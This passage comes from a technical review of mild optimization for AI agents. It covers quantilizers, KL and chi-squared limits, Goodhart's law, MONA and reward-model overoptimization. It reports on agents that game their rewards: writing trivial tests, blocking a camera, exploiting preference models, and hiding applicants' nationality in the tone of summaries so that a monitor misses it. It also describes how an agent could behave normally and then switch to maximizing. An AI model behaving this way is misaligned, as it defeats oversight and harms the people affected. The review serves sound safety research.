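| Never above *c* | Quantilizer | Its average proxy reward − *k*/*q* − (1 − *q*)*c*/*q* |
| Never below −*c* | Maximizer or imitator, whichever is higher | Highest proxy reward − *c*, or the base policy's average proxy reward − *k* |
| No limit | Imitator | The base policy's average proxy reward − *k* |

Taylor's argument still works if the omitted part has an upper limit *c*. The shortfall from *c* is never negative, so we can treat it as a hidden cost. This cost averages at most *k* + *c* under the base policy and at most (*k* + *c*)/*q* under the quantilizer, which gives the formula in the table. There is no guarantee for an agent that might take an action the base policy never takes, because the base policy's behaviour gives no information about how bad that action is.

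The quantilizer loses its advantage when the part the score omits has a lower limit but no upper one. Suppose no marketing plan can be more than 3 points worse than its score. The maximizer then gets at least 12 − 3 = 9. In the quantilizer's worst case, every plan it might pick is 3 points worse than its score, while large hidden benefits in the plans it excludes keep the base policy's average unchanged. With *q* = 0.2, it gets only 5.15. If plans can be 20 points worse than their scores, the guarantees fall to −8 for the maximizer and −11.85 for the quantilizer, so imitation has the best guarantee, 3.90.

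If what the score omits has no limit in either direction, any departure from the base policy can be arbitrarily bad. For example, last year's newsletter might keep thousands of existing customers loyal, a benefit that a forecast of new sign-ups leaves out. An agent that sends it less often than the marketers did could lose more than it gains from all its other choices. MIRI similarly reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad, because the agent might keep the harms and lose the benefits that used to offset them.

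Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where the main concern is side effects, such as fraud or damage, and the score already counts most of the benefits. They suit broad, open-ended jobs less well, because skilled people do many useful things that nobody thinks to measure. However, the theorems describe worst cases, and in Carey's simulations quantilizers outperformed maximizers even on tasks where the theorems give no guarantee.

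### Heavy-tailed errors

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that whether this happens depends critically on the tail of the proxy's errors, meaning how often very large errors occur.

Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a software bug adds an enormous bonus to the scores of a random 1% of options. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 gains an average of 1.62σ in true reward over the base policy. With *q* = 0.05 it gains 1.72σ, but with *q* = 0.02 it gains only 1.33σ, because half of its choices are options with the bug. With *q* = 0.01 it picks only options with the bug, so it gains nothing on average, the same as a maximizer.

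Heavy-tailed errors cause a worse problem for agents under a KL limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no true gain, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart". Suppose the error follows the Pareto distribution used earlier, with an average of 2, and the true reward is normal. Under the base policy, errors above a million occur once in a trillion decisions. An agent that makes them occur once in a thousand decisions, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward from about 2 to about 2,000. Its KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, so by the σ√(2*K*) limit its true gain is at most 0.2σ, and it is zero if the errors are independent of the true reward.

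The agent's closeness to its base policy does not help the customer. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence could make the million-point errors at most about 2% more likely.

Optimization helps again if the errors have thin enough tails and are independent of the true reward. The table combines results from Kwa and colleagues with the summary in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). It assumes this independence and a true reward with no upper limit.

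| Tail of the true reward | Tail of the errors | Effect of selecting for ever higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | True reward keeps rising |
| Light | Heavy | True reward falls back to the base policy's average |
| Heavy | Light | True reward keeps rising, and the score stays informative |
| Heavy | Heavy | Depends on which tail is heavier |

The true reward keeps rising in the first row if the errors' tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does. If the true reward and the error are both normal with the same standard deviation, half of any gain in proxy reward is real on average. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 then still gets 55% of the true gain that a maximizer with a million options would get, the same share as with a perfect score. Imperfect scores therefore do not automatically favour mild designs. If the errors are small, random and independent,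 mild designs give up the same share of the true gain as they would with a perfect score.

Independence between error and true reward is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of true reward, and whose errors are normally distributed but occur only on options of middling quality. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling options with large positive errors, so the true reward behind them stays middling however high the scores go. The researchers suspect that a similar dependence explains why language models can get worse when training pushes their scores too high, even though the scores look light-tailed.

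Majka and El-Mhamdi work out how dependence between the true reward and the error affects the result in two cases. In one, both are normal, with variances *A* and *B* and covariance *C*. When the proxy reward is a high value *m*, the average true reward is about *m* × (*A* + *C*)/(*A* + *B* + 2*C*). This is positive whenever the true reward varies more than the error. It can be negative if the error varies more and tends to be largest where the true reward is low. With *A* = 1, *B* = 4 and *C* = −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers the average true reward by a quarter of a point.

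In their other case, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be large where the true reward is small. Selecting for higher scores then pushes the true reward towards zero, its minimum. In one version, the true reward averages 1 under the base policy but only about 0.003 among options whose scores exceed 20.

Designers could avoid heavy-tailed errors by capping the score, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can create a new error when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a capped score gives a stock-trading agent no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

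### When the base policy is a learned imitation

The guarantees so far compare an agent with its base policy. In practice, the base policy is usually a model trained to predict what trusted people do, and it can assign some probability to actions they would never take. Suppose the people never press a certain button but the model gives pressing it a probability of 0.1%. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the people.

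Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this gap can make a KL limit nearly useless. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns a weight to every computer program that might describe how the trusted people behave. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. The imitator then shifts weight towards the programs that best predict the people's behaviour.

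The proof uses events that have never happened before, such as the first decision after a certain date:

- Take any program that describes the people's behaviour, and write a second version that behaves identically until the new event and then maximizes the proxy reward.
- The second version is longer only by the bits needed to describe the event, the proxy reward and a target score. Call this number *D*. Its starting weight is at least 1/2^*D* of the original's.
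- Both versions have made the same predictions about everything so far, so no amount of past data can change their relative weight.
- When the event occurs, at least about 1/2^*D* of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts that the people will start maximizing. An agent that does so has a KL divergence of at most about *D* × ln 2 nats.

If *D* is 30 bits, the agent's total KL divergence for the rest of its existence is about 21 nats, or about 0.00002 nats per decision over a million decisions. More training data hardly helps, because there are always simple events that have not happened yet. An agent can also behave normally until such an event occurs and save its whole KL budget for that moment.

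A smaller budget still leaves a substantial risk. If maximizing has a weight of 1 in 2³⁰, an agent with a KL budget of 1.75 nats could switch to it 10% of the time. A quantilizer that ranks whole plans with *q* = 0.2 has a slightly smaller KL divergence, but could switch with a probability of at most about 1 in 200 million. Capping how much more likely each plan can become is far more robust to this problem, provided that 1/*q* is much smaller than 2^*D*.

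Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was a separate program's score, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was also the base policy. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

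The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, so long runs of silence earned a reliable reward. With a KL budget of 20 nats, most of the divergence needed for silence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added very little. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole budget moving towards silence and only partly succeeded.

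GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. It rated the 10-nat agent's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 82% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversations while keeping the total budget fixed left silence about as common under 10 nats but made it more common under 20.

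Over the whole conversation, a budget of 10 nats allows as much KL divergence as a quantilizer with *q* of about 1 in 22,000, even though it looks tight at about 0.04 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from human behaviour than its KL divergence from Mixtral suggests.

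The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a KL limit relative to a language model still permits simple behaviour that people would rarely choose, and that reinforcement learning can find it. It had no unconstrained agent, so it doesn't measure how much proxy reward an agent loses under the limit. In the theorem's idealized setting, the agent loses almost none, because the KL limit hardly constrains it.

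### Better base policies and stricter limits

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the trusted people's behaviour assigns to it. When the explanations differ, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves.

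The agent now loses performance in a different way, by stopping to ask. Its requests become rarer over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but there can still be many. Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator efficiently, so the researchers could not test it. They expect it to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that maximizes its score most of the time but hands control to trusted mentors in unfamiliar situations. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a large negative reward is possible. After long experience of good rewards, it sees little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted reward drops below a fixed level, and also at random times so that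 the agent can learn from the mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that simple kinds of event, such as sending an email to a head of government, happen for the first time only when a mentor is in control. The first result compares the agent with its mentors, not with an unrestrained maximizer, so it doesn't limit the performance loss, which could be large for a long time. Under the schedule in their theorem, with a discount factor of 0.99 (so that a reward 100 steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one), random exploration alone would leave mentors in control about 70% of the time around the millionth decision, falling to about 4% by the trillionth.

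Designers could also keep an ordinary base policy and replace KL divergence with a stricter measure. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each action has become. Laidlaw and colleagues have proved a safety guarantee for the chi-squared divergence, which averages the increase itself. The agent that made million-point errors a billion times as likely had a KL divergence of 0.02 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. A quantilizer is stricter still, because it caps the increase for every action.

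Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence is not an improvement. Total variation distance measures how much probability an agent has moved, regardless of where. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under this limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize its proxy reward, even if its base policy imitates the trusted people perfectly. A limit on KL divergence at least prevents the agent from doing anything that is impossible under the base policy.

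Stricter limits cost more when the high scores are real, as the Pareto example in the previous section showed.

### Worst cases and typical losses

Taylor's and Carey's guarantees describe the worst case their assumptions allow, which may be far from what usually happens. At *q* = 0.01, the guarantee in the marketing example was a true reward of at least −32. The actual reward was −10, and it would have been 12 if plan J had been an honest campaign.

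Kwa et al. and Cohen et al. prove that certain bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa et al. think that ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to raise both the score and the KL divergence than to settle on a catastrophic policy with very little divergence. They consider the danger greater when designers fix the KL divergence at a target value, because an agent that already scores highly may gain more from extreme errors in the score than from good work.

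A company choosing between designs needs to know how often top-scoring options are bad, and no proof can establish that for a real task. Suppose plan J is harmful with probability *x* and honest otherwise. The maximizer's expected true reward is 12 − 22*x*, and that of the quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 is 7.05 − 1.1*x*. The maximizer therefore does better on average only if *x* is below about 24%.

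## Experiments in simulated environments

Simulations cannot show how often top-scoring options are bad in real work, because researchers usually choose environments with a known flaw in the score. A maximizer nearly always fails in such environments, so showing that a mild optimizer beats it proves little. Comparing the mild optimizer with its base policy and with an agent trained on the true reward is more informative.

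### Early tests of quantilizers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied agents that sometimes observe the wrong reward because of a bug, a faulty sensor or tampering. It proved that no agent can do reliably well without some assumption about which rewards are wrong. It therefore assumed that at most *k* of the environment's *N* states show a wrong reward, and that high rewards are common. Specifically, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for any level δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

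Their agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. This makes it a satisficer that chooses at random, and therefore also a quantilizer, with a base policy that gives every state the same probability. In the worst case, all *k* faulty states are on the list and are worth nothing. The list contains at least (1 − δ)*N* states, so the average true reward is at least

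δ × (1 − *k*/((1 − δ)*N*))

The agent's guaranteed reward is highest when the threshold δ is 1 − √(*k*/*N*), where *k* of the *N* states are faulty. If one state in a thousand is faulty, the best threshold is about 0.97, and the agent loses at most about 6% of the highest possible reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can lose nearly all of it under the same assumptions.

Everitt and colleagues then ran an experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One faulty tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and every other tile was worth 0.1. The table gives averages over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method.

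| Goal tiles | Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 |
| 1 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 |
| 1 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 |
| 4 | Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| 4 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| 4 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The Q-learning agent moved at random 10% of the time. A perfect maximizer would have stayed on the faulty tile and observed a reward of almost 1. The quantilizer with four goal tiles and δ = 0.8 gave up less than 9% of that proxy reward and got 85% of the best available true reward.

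The results with one goal tile are harder to interpret. Every tile showed either 0.1 or at least 0.9, so both thresholds in the table select the same two tiles. The agent should have ended up on the goal tile in about half of the runs, which would give an average true reward of 0.45. The reported averages are lower than this and differ widely from each other, so something other than the threshold must have affected them.

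In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three more complex tasks, using recordings of people playing as the base policy.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer learned | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Minus one point per time step | To stay on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Distance travelled plus time before the episode ends | To lean forward and fall over | 3,835 |
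| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | To trap the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction *q*, and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey also trained a network to imitate all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the proxy reward. The quantilizers were run with five random seeds.

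The quantilizers got more true reward than the maximizer in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only with *q* = 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract is more positive, stating that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". It is also not entirely clear which settings Carey tested, because the main text gives a range of *q* from 0.125 to 0.5, while the caption of the results chart lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The one clear win over imitation used a setting outside the range in the text.

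The shortage of demonstrations may explain some of the weak results. With *q* = 0.01, the network was trained on about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A network that sees so few examples may imitate them badly, which could cancel the benefit of choosing better ones. In Video Pinball, lowering *q* did not clearly raise the proxy reward, whereas it would in a true quantilizer. Video Pinball was also the only one of the three tasks where Carey's theorems guarantee a quantilizer's performance.

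### A penalty on where the agent ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied penalties for moving away from a base policy. They assume only that the proxy reward and the true reward have a positive correlation, *r*, across the situations the base policy encounters. Their theorem puts a lower limit on the true reward that an agent gains over its base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

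Each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of *p*/*b* − 1 over the agent's time, where *p* and *b* are the shares of time that the agent and the base policy spend in each situation. Later steps count for less.

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to a standard deviation of 1 and subtracting *r* times the true reward from the proxy reward. The remainder has variance 1 − *r*² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an agent can raise the average of any quantity by at most that quantity's standard deviation times √χ². The proxy gain minus *r* times the true gain is therefore at most √((1 − *r*²) × χ²), and rearranging this gives the theorem.

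In the marketing example, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.61 and the base policy's true reward is 3.90. The theorem gives the following guarantees.

| Agent | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.2 | 1.44 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 5.95 |
| KL-regularized agent, β = 2 | 0.90 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 3.03 |
| Maximizer | 4.61 | 99 | −16.7 | −10.00 |

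The quantilizer is further from the base policy than the KL-regularized agent by KL divergence but closer by chi-squared divergence. In this example, the chi-squared divergence ranks the three agents in the same order as their true rewards. Only the quantilizer has a guarantee above the base policy's 3.90.

An agent that maximizes this guarantee can still miss large improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero, so the agent does no better by that measure than if it copied the base policy.

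The usual KL penalty in language-model training compares the agent's actions with the base policy's at each step. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in true reward when actions affect later situations. In their counterexample, the base policy occasionally leaves a good state and can never return. If the base policy leaves with a probability of 1% at each step and the agent raises this to 2%, the KL divergence is only about 0.004 nats per step, but the agent stays in the good state for an average of 50 steps instead of 100.

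This distinction doesn't matter for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, because its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

### How much of the possible improvement survives

Laidlaw and colleagues compared action-level penalties with penalties on where the agent ends up, in five environments:

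- **Traffic control:** A few self-driving cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commute times. Without a penalty, a car blocks the on-ramp so that highway traffic can move faster.
- **Glucose control:** The agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. The true reward measures health risk, but the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
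- **Pandemic policy:** The agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out political costs.
- **Tomato watering:** A robot waters tomatoes in a small grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered.
- **Chatbot training:** A small model of human preferences provides the proxy, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best strength for each penalty. The percentages show how much of the possible improvement an agent captured, where 0% is the base policy and 100% is an agent trained on the true reward. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

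| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action-level KL penalty | Best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 (70%) | −1.15 (84%) | −0.93 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 (−3%) | −47.6 (86%) | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 (0.6%) | −10.24 (21%) | −2.65 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 (18%) | 9.17 (124%) | 8.54 |
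| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | No result |

Agents without a penalty did far worse than the base policy in every environment. With the best penalty, the agent missed about 15% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but 79% in the pandemic task. These losses come partly from the penalty and partly from the flawed proxy, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

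A chi-squared penalty worked best in every environment except the pandemic task, where a KL penalty on the states the agent visited did better. In that task, the best chi-squared penalty captured only 16% of the improvement. The base policy imitated a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that real governments used. A good policy may differ so much from these that any agent close to them must do much worse, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

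The tomato result shows that training on the true reward does not always produce the best possible agent. Laidlaw and colleagues made the base policy for this task by training an agent on the true reward and then adding 10% random moves. Staying close to this nearly optimal policy may have made learning easier.

In the chatbot environment, both penalties helped a little, but the KL penalty was less reliable. When a separate language model compared the trained chatbots with the base model, it preferred the chi-squared version in 52 to 54% of cases in all five runs. It preferred the KL version in a median of 51.5% of cases, but in only 12% in one run. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the larger preference model because they found that a chatbot could learn to exploit that model too.

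### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The percentages are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty. A real designer can't do this, and choosing the wrong strength can greatly lower the true reward. In traffic control, raising the action-level KL penalty by a factor of 2.5 improved the median true reward from about −45.7 to −1.33. In glucose control, only three of the seven strengths tested for the best penalty beat the base policy. Penalties that were too weak allowed reward hacking, and the strongest one also did worse than the base policy.

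Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that the right strength of KL regularization is hard to judge when overseers can't detect reward hacking, and that distance from the base policy isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is. A quantilizer's designer has similar difficulty choosing *q* and the base policy.

The results of Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that designers may be able to set the penalty in advance. In every environment except the chatbot, the best chi-squared penalty multiplied √χ² by a fifth of the proxy reward's standard deviation under the base policy. A designer could calculate this multiplier without knowing the true reward, but would still have to decide whether the penalty should track only the states the agent visits or also its actions in them. In traffic control, a penalty of this strength gave a median of −42.2 when it tracked only states and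 −1.15 when it also tracked actions.

### Limiting how far ahead an agent optimizes

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) reinforces each action using only the reward for the current step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also counts rewards that follow later. The reward for a step includes an overseer's judgement of whether the step will be useful, which the overseer must make without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can then learn long plans that people understand and approve of, but training does not reinforce setting up a trick because it pays off several steps later.

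Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times and then write code that returned a constant answer. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to normal use.

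The second environment shows more exactly how much measured performance a restrained agent can lose. The model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. In the constructed data, nationality predicted the correct label every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Each correct decision earned 1 point and each wrong decision lost 1. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, compared with 1.0 for an agent that uses it.

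The MONA agent reached roughly 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor that checked the summaries for references to nationality missed this. A bank that looked only at the measured score would prefer the ordinary agent, even though it discriminates.

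In the third environment, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both, which earned about twice the intended reward, not counting a small penalty for each step. The MONA agent did not learn this trick. When Farquhar and colleagues let the agent optimize further ahead, it used the trick more often. But when they made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

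Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction environment, where they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude. Instead, the agents learned to bid up to their limits under both methods. The longer horizon gave no lasting advantage, but the researchers suspected problems with their training setup.

How much MONA reduces performance depends on how good the overseer's approval is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval, the agent gets as much reward as an optimal one. If the approval is based on the results an expert would expect to get, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But an agent trained this way is unlikely to learn good strategies that look like mistakes to people. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. In 2025, they thought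 MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended it mainly for much more capable ones.

### Larger models and the difficulty of training a quantilizer

The failures demonstrated in the older, small environments also occur in language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a well-known set of safety gridworlds to text, including a version of the tomato task. Without training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 in observed reward but only 3.4 in true reward, out of a maximum of about 15.

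Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training widened the gap between observed and true reward, because the models settled on strategies that earned reward quickly before they had discovered safer ones. Adding a bonus for more varied behaviour did not solve the problem. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a base policy that chooses every action equally often, which suggests that restraint helps little when the base policy contains no information about good behaviour.

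A quantilizer could make better use of a good base policy than an agent with an action-level KL penalty, but it is much harder to train. A language model already calculates the probabilities needed for the KL penalty. Training a quantilizer also requires finding the threshold for the top fraction *q* of the base policy's results, which can differ for every task.

Carey's method of filtering demonstrations avoids recalculating the threshold for each new situation, but it discards most of the data. To train on 1,000 examples with *q* = 0.01, a designer would need to collect 100,000. The trained network only approximates the selected behaviour, so it may make some actions more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the base policy.

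Everitt and colleagues designed a more general quantilizer for tasks where an agent can't stay in one good state. They found that picking at random among high-scoring policies is not enough, since many of those policies may collect their reward from the same faulty state. Their agent instead chooses among policies that get their reward from different states. This requires estimating the value of every policy that doesn't change over time, which they considered impractical. They left an efficient version as an open question.

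The simpler approach of sampling from the base policy and keeping a good result is practical for text, where a program can discard the rejected drafts. An agent that sends emails or moves money can't carry out 100 plans and then undo 99 of them. It would have to predict each plan's results first, and a plan could then rank first because of a prediction error.

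## Experiments with language models trained on learned preference scores

Selecting among drafts of text is easy, but their true reward is hard to measure because no formula can calculate it. When someone asks a language model for advice or a summary, the true reward is how good that person would judge the answer to be.

Developers therefore train a reward model to predict people's judgements. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from many such comparisons to give each answer a score. If one answer scores *x* points higher than another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which is 73% for a gap of 1 point and 88% for a gap of 2. This score is the proxy reward.

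Checking the proxy against human judgments throughout training would take a huge number of comparisons, so researchers usually replace the people with a "gold" reward model, which is typically larger than the proxy. They use the gold model's scores to pick the winner of each comparison, train the proxy on those comparisons, and then treat the gold score as the true reward.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

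Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this kind. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The base policies were GPT-3 models trained to imitate human-written answers. The researchers optimized these policies against each proxy, with either best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

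The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Two simple curves describe the gain in gold reward over the base policy, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence:

- Best-of-*n*: gain = *d* × (*A* − *B* × *d*)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = *d* × (*A* − *B* × ln *d*)

The constants *A* and *B* depend on the proxy and the method. *A* sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and *B* sets how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that rise. Larger proxies have a smaller *B*, so the gold reward peaks later and higher.

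The first term has the same square-root form as the σ√(2*K*) limit on the gain from a given KL budget. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. If those scores were normally distributed, *A* could not exceed √2 (about 1.41), even with a perfect proxy.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using data from up to 1,000 draws, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats.

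### What it costs to stop too early or too late

The slope of the best-of-*n* curve is *A* − 2*Bd*, so the gold reward peaks at *d* = *A*/(2*B*). The KL divergence there is *A*²/(4*B*²) and the gain is *A*²/(4*B*). For example, with *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws, and the gain is 1.25 standard deviations. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak's *d*, or four times its KL divergence.

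For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where ln *d* = *A*/*B* − 1. If *x* is an agent's *d* divided by *d* at the peak, the agent gets a fraction *x*(2 − *x*) of the peak gain with best-of-*n* and *x*(1 − ln *x*) with reinforcement learning. For a given *x*, these fractions are the same for every proxy.

| KL divergence, compared with the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-*n* | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
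|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

An agent that stops at half the ideal KL divergence loses only 5 to 9% of the possible gain. An agent that goes to twice the ideal loses more, and the difference between undershooting and overshooting grows with the size of the error. A designer who is unsure of the ideal should therefore aim below their best estimate of it.

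A KL budget that suits one optimization method may not suit another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve a similar gain, although it eventually reached a higher peak. Policy size had much less effect on the suitable budget. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

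### A KL penalty as early stopping

Those reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base policy. A penalized agent's gold reward followed the same curve as an unpenalized agent's but stopped partway along it. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward.

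In this experiment, the penalty neither raised nor lowered the gold reward at a given KL divergence. It affected performance only through the KL divergence at which it stopped the agent. A rival developer could do just as well without a penalty by saving a copy of the model when the true reward peaked, provided they could identify that point.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent behaviour. This limit seemed to prevent overoptimization better than the explicit penalty did, and they did not know why.

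### How much optimization the preference data can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons is more reliable, so it should justify a larger KL budget. Gao and colleagues saw very little improvement over chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and steady improvement after that, but they found no simple law. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one, in which the largest possible gain grows with √min(ln *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons.

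In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and a fraction *f* of all responses suits any given prompt. The argument for the data limit has three steps:

- *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*fM* suit the prompt.
- The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those is no better on average than following the base policy.
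- The agent can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2*fM* responses, and the best of *N* normal scores is on average at most σ√(2 ln *N*) above the mean.

Together with the KL limit, this gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*fM*)))

Picking one response out of *N* equally likely ones takes ln *N* nats. With a budget of ln(1 + 2*fM*), the agent can single out the best response it has any information about. A larger budget would let it be more selective, but the agent would have no information to guide the extra selection. An agent that stops at this budget therefore gains as much as an unrestrained agent that learned from the same comparisons.

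If 1% of responses suit each prompt and the designers have 300,000 comparisons, the useful budget is at most 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would add 2.3 nats and raise the limit on the gain by only 12%, from 4.2σ to 4.7σ.

The theorem is a better guide to how the budget should grow than to its exact size. Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure that compares every pair in a set of about √(2*M*) responses and comes within a constant factor of the limit. In the example, this procedure can use only about 2 nats, far less than 8.7. The fraction *f* is also a simplification, and designers cannot easily measure it.

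To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-*n* reached with each. For the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while √*M* explained 80.3% and *M* explained 57.1%. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, and when the researchers replaced best-of-*n* with an approximation of a KL-regularized agent.

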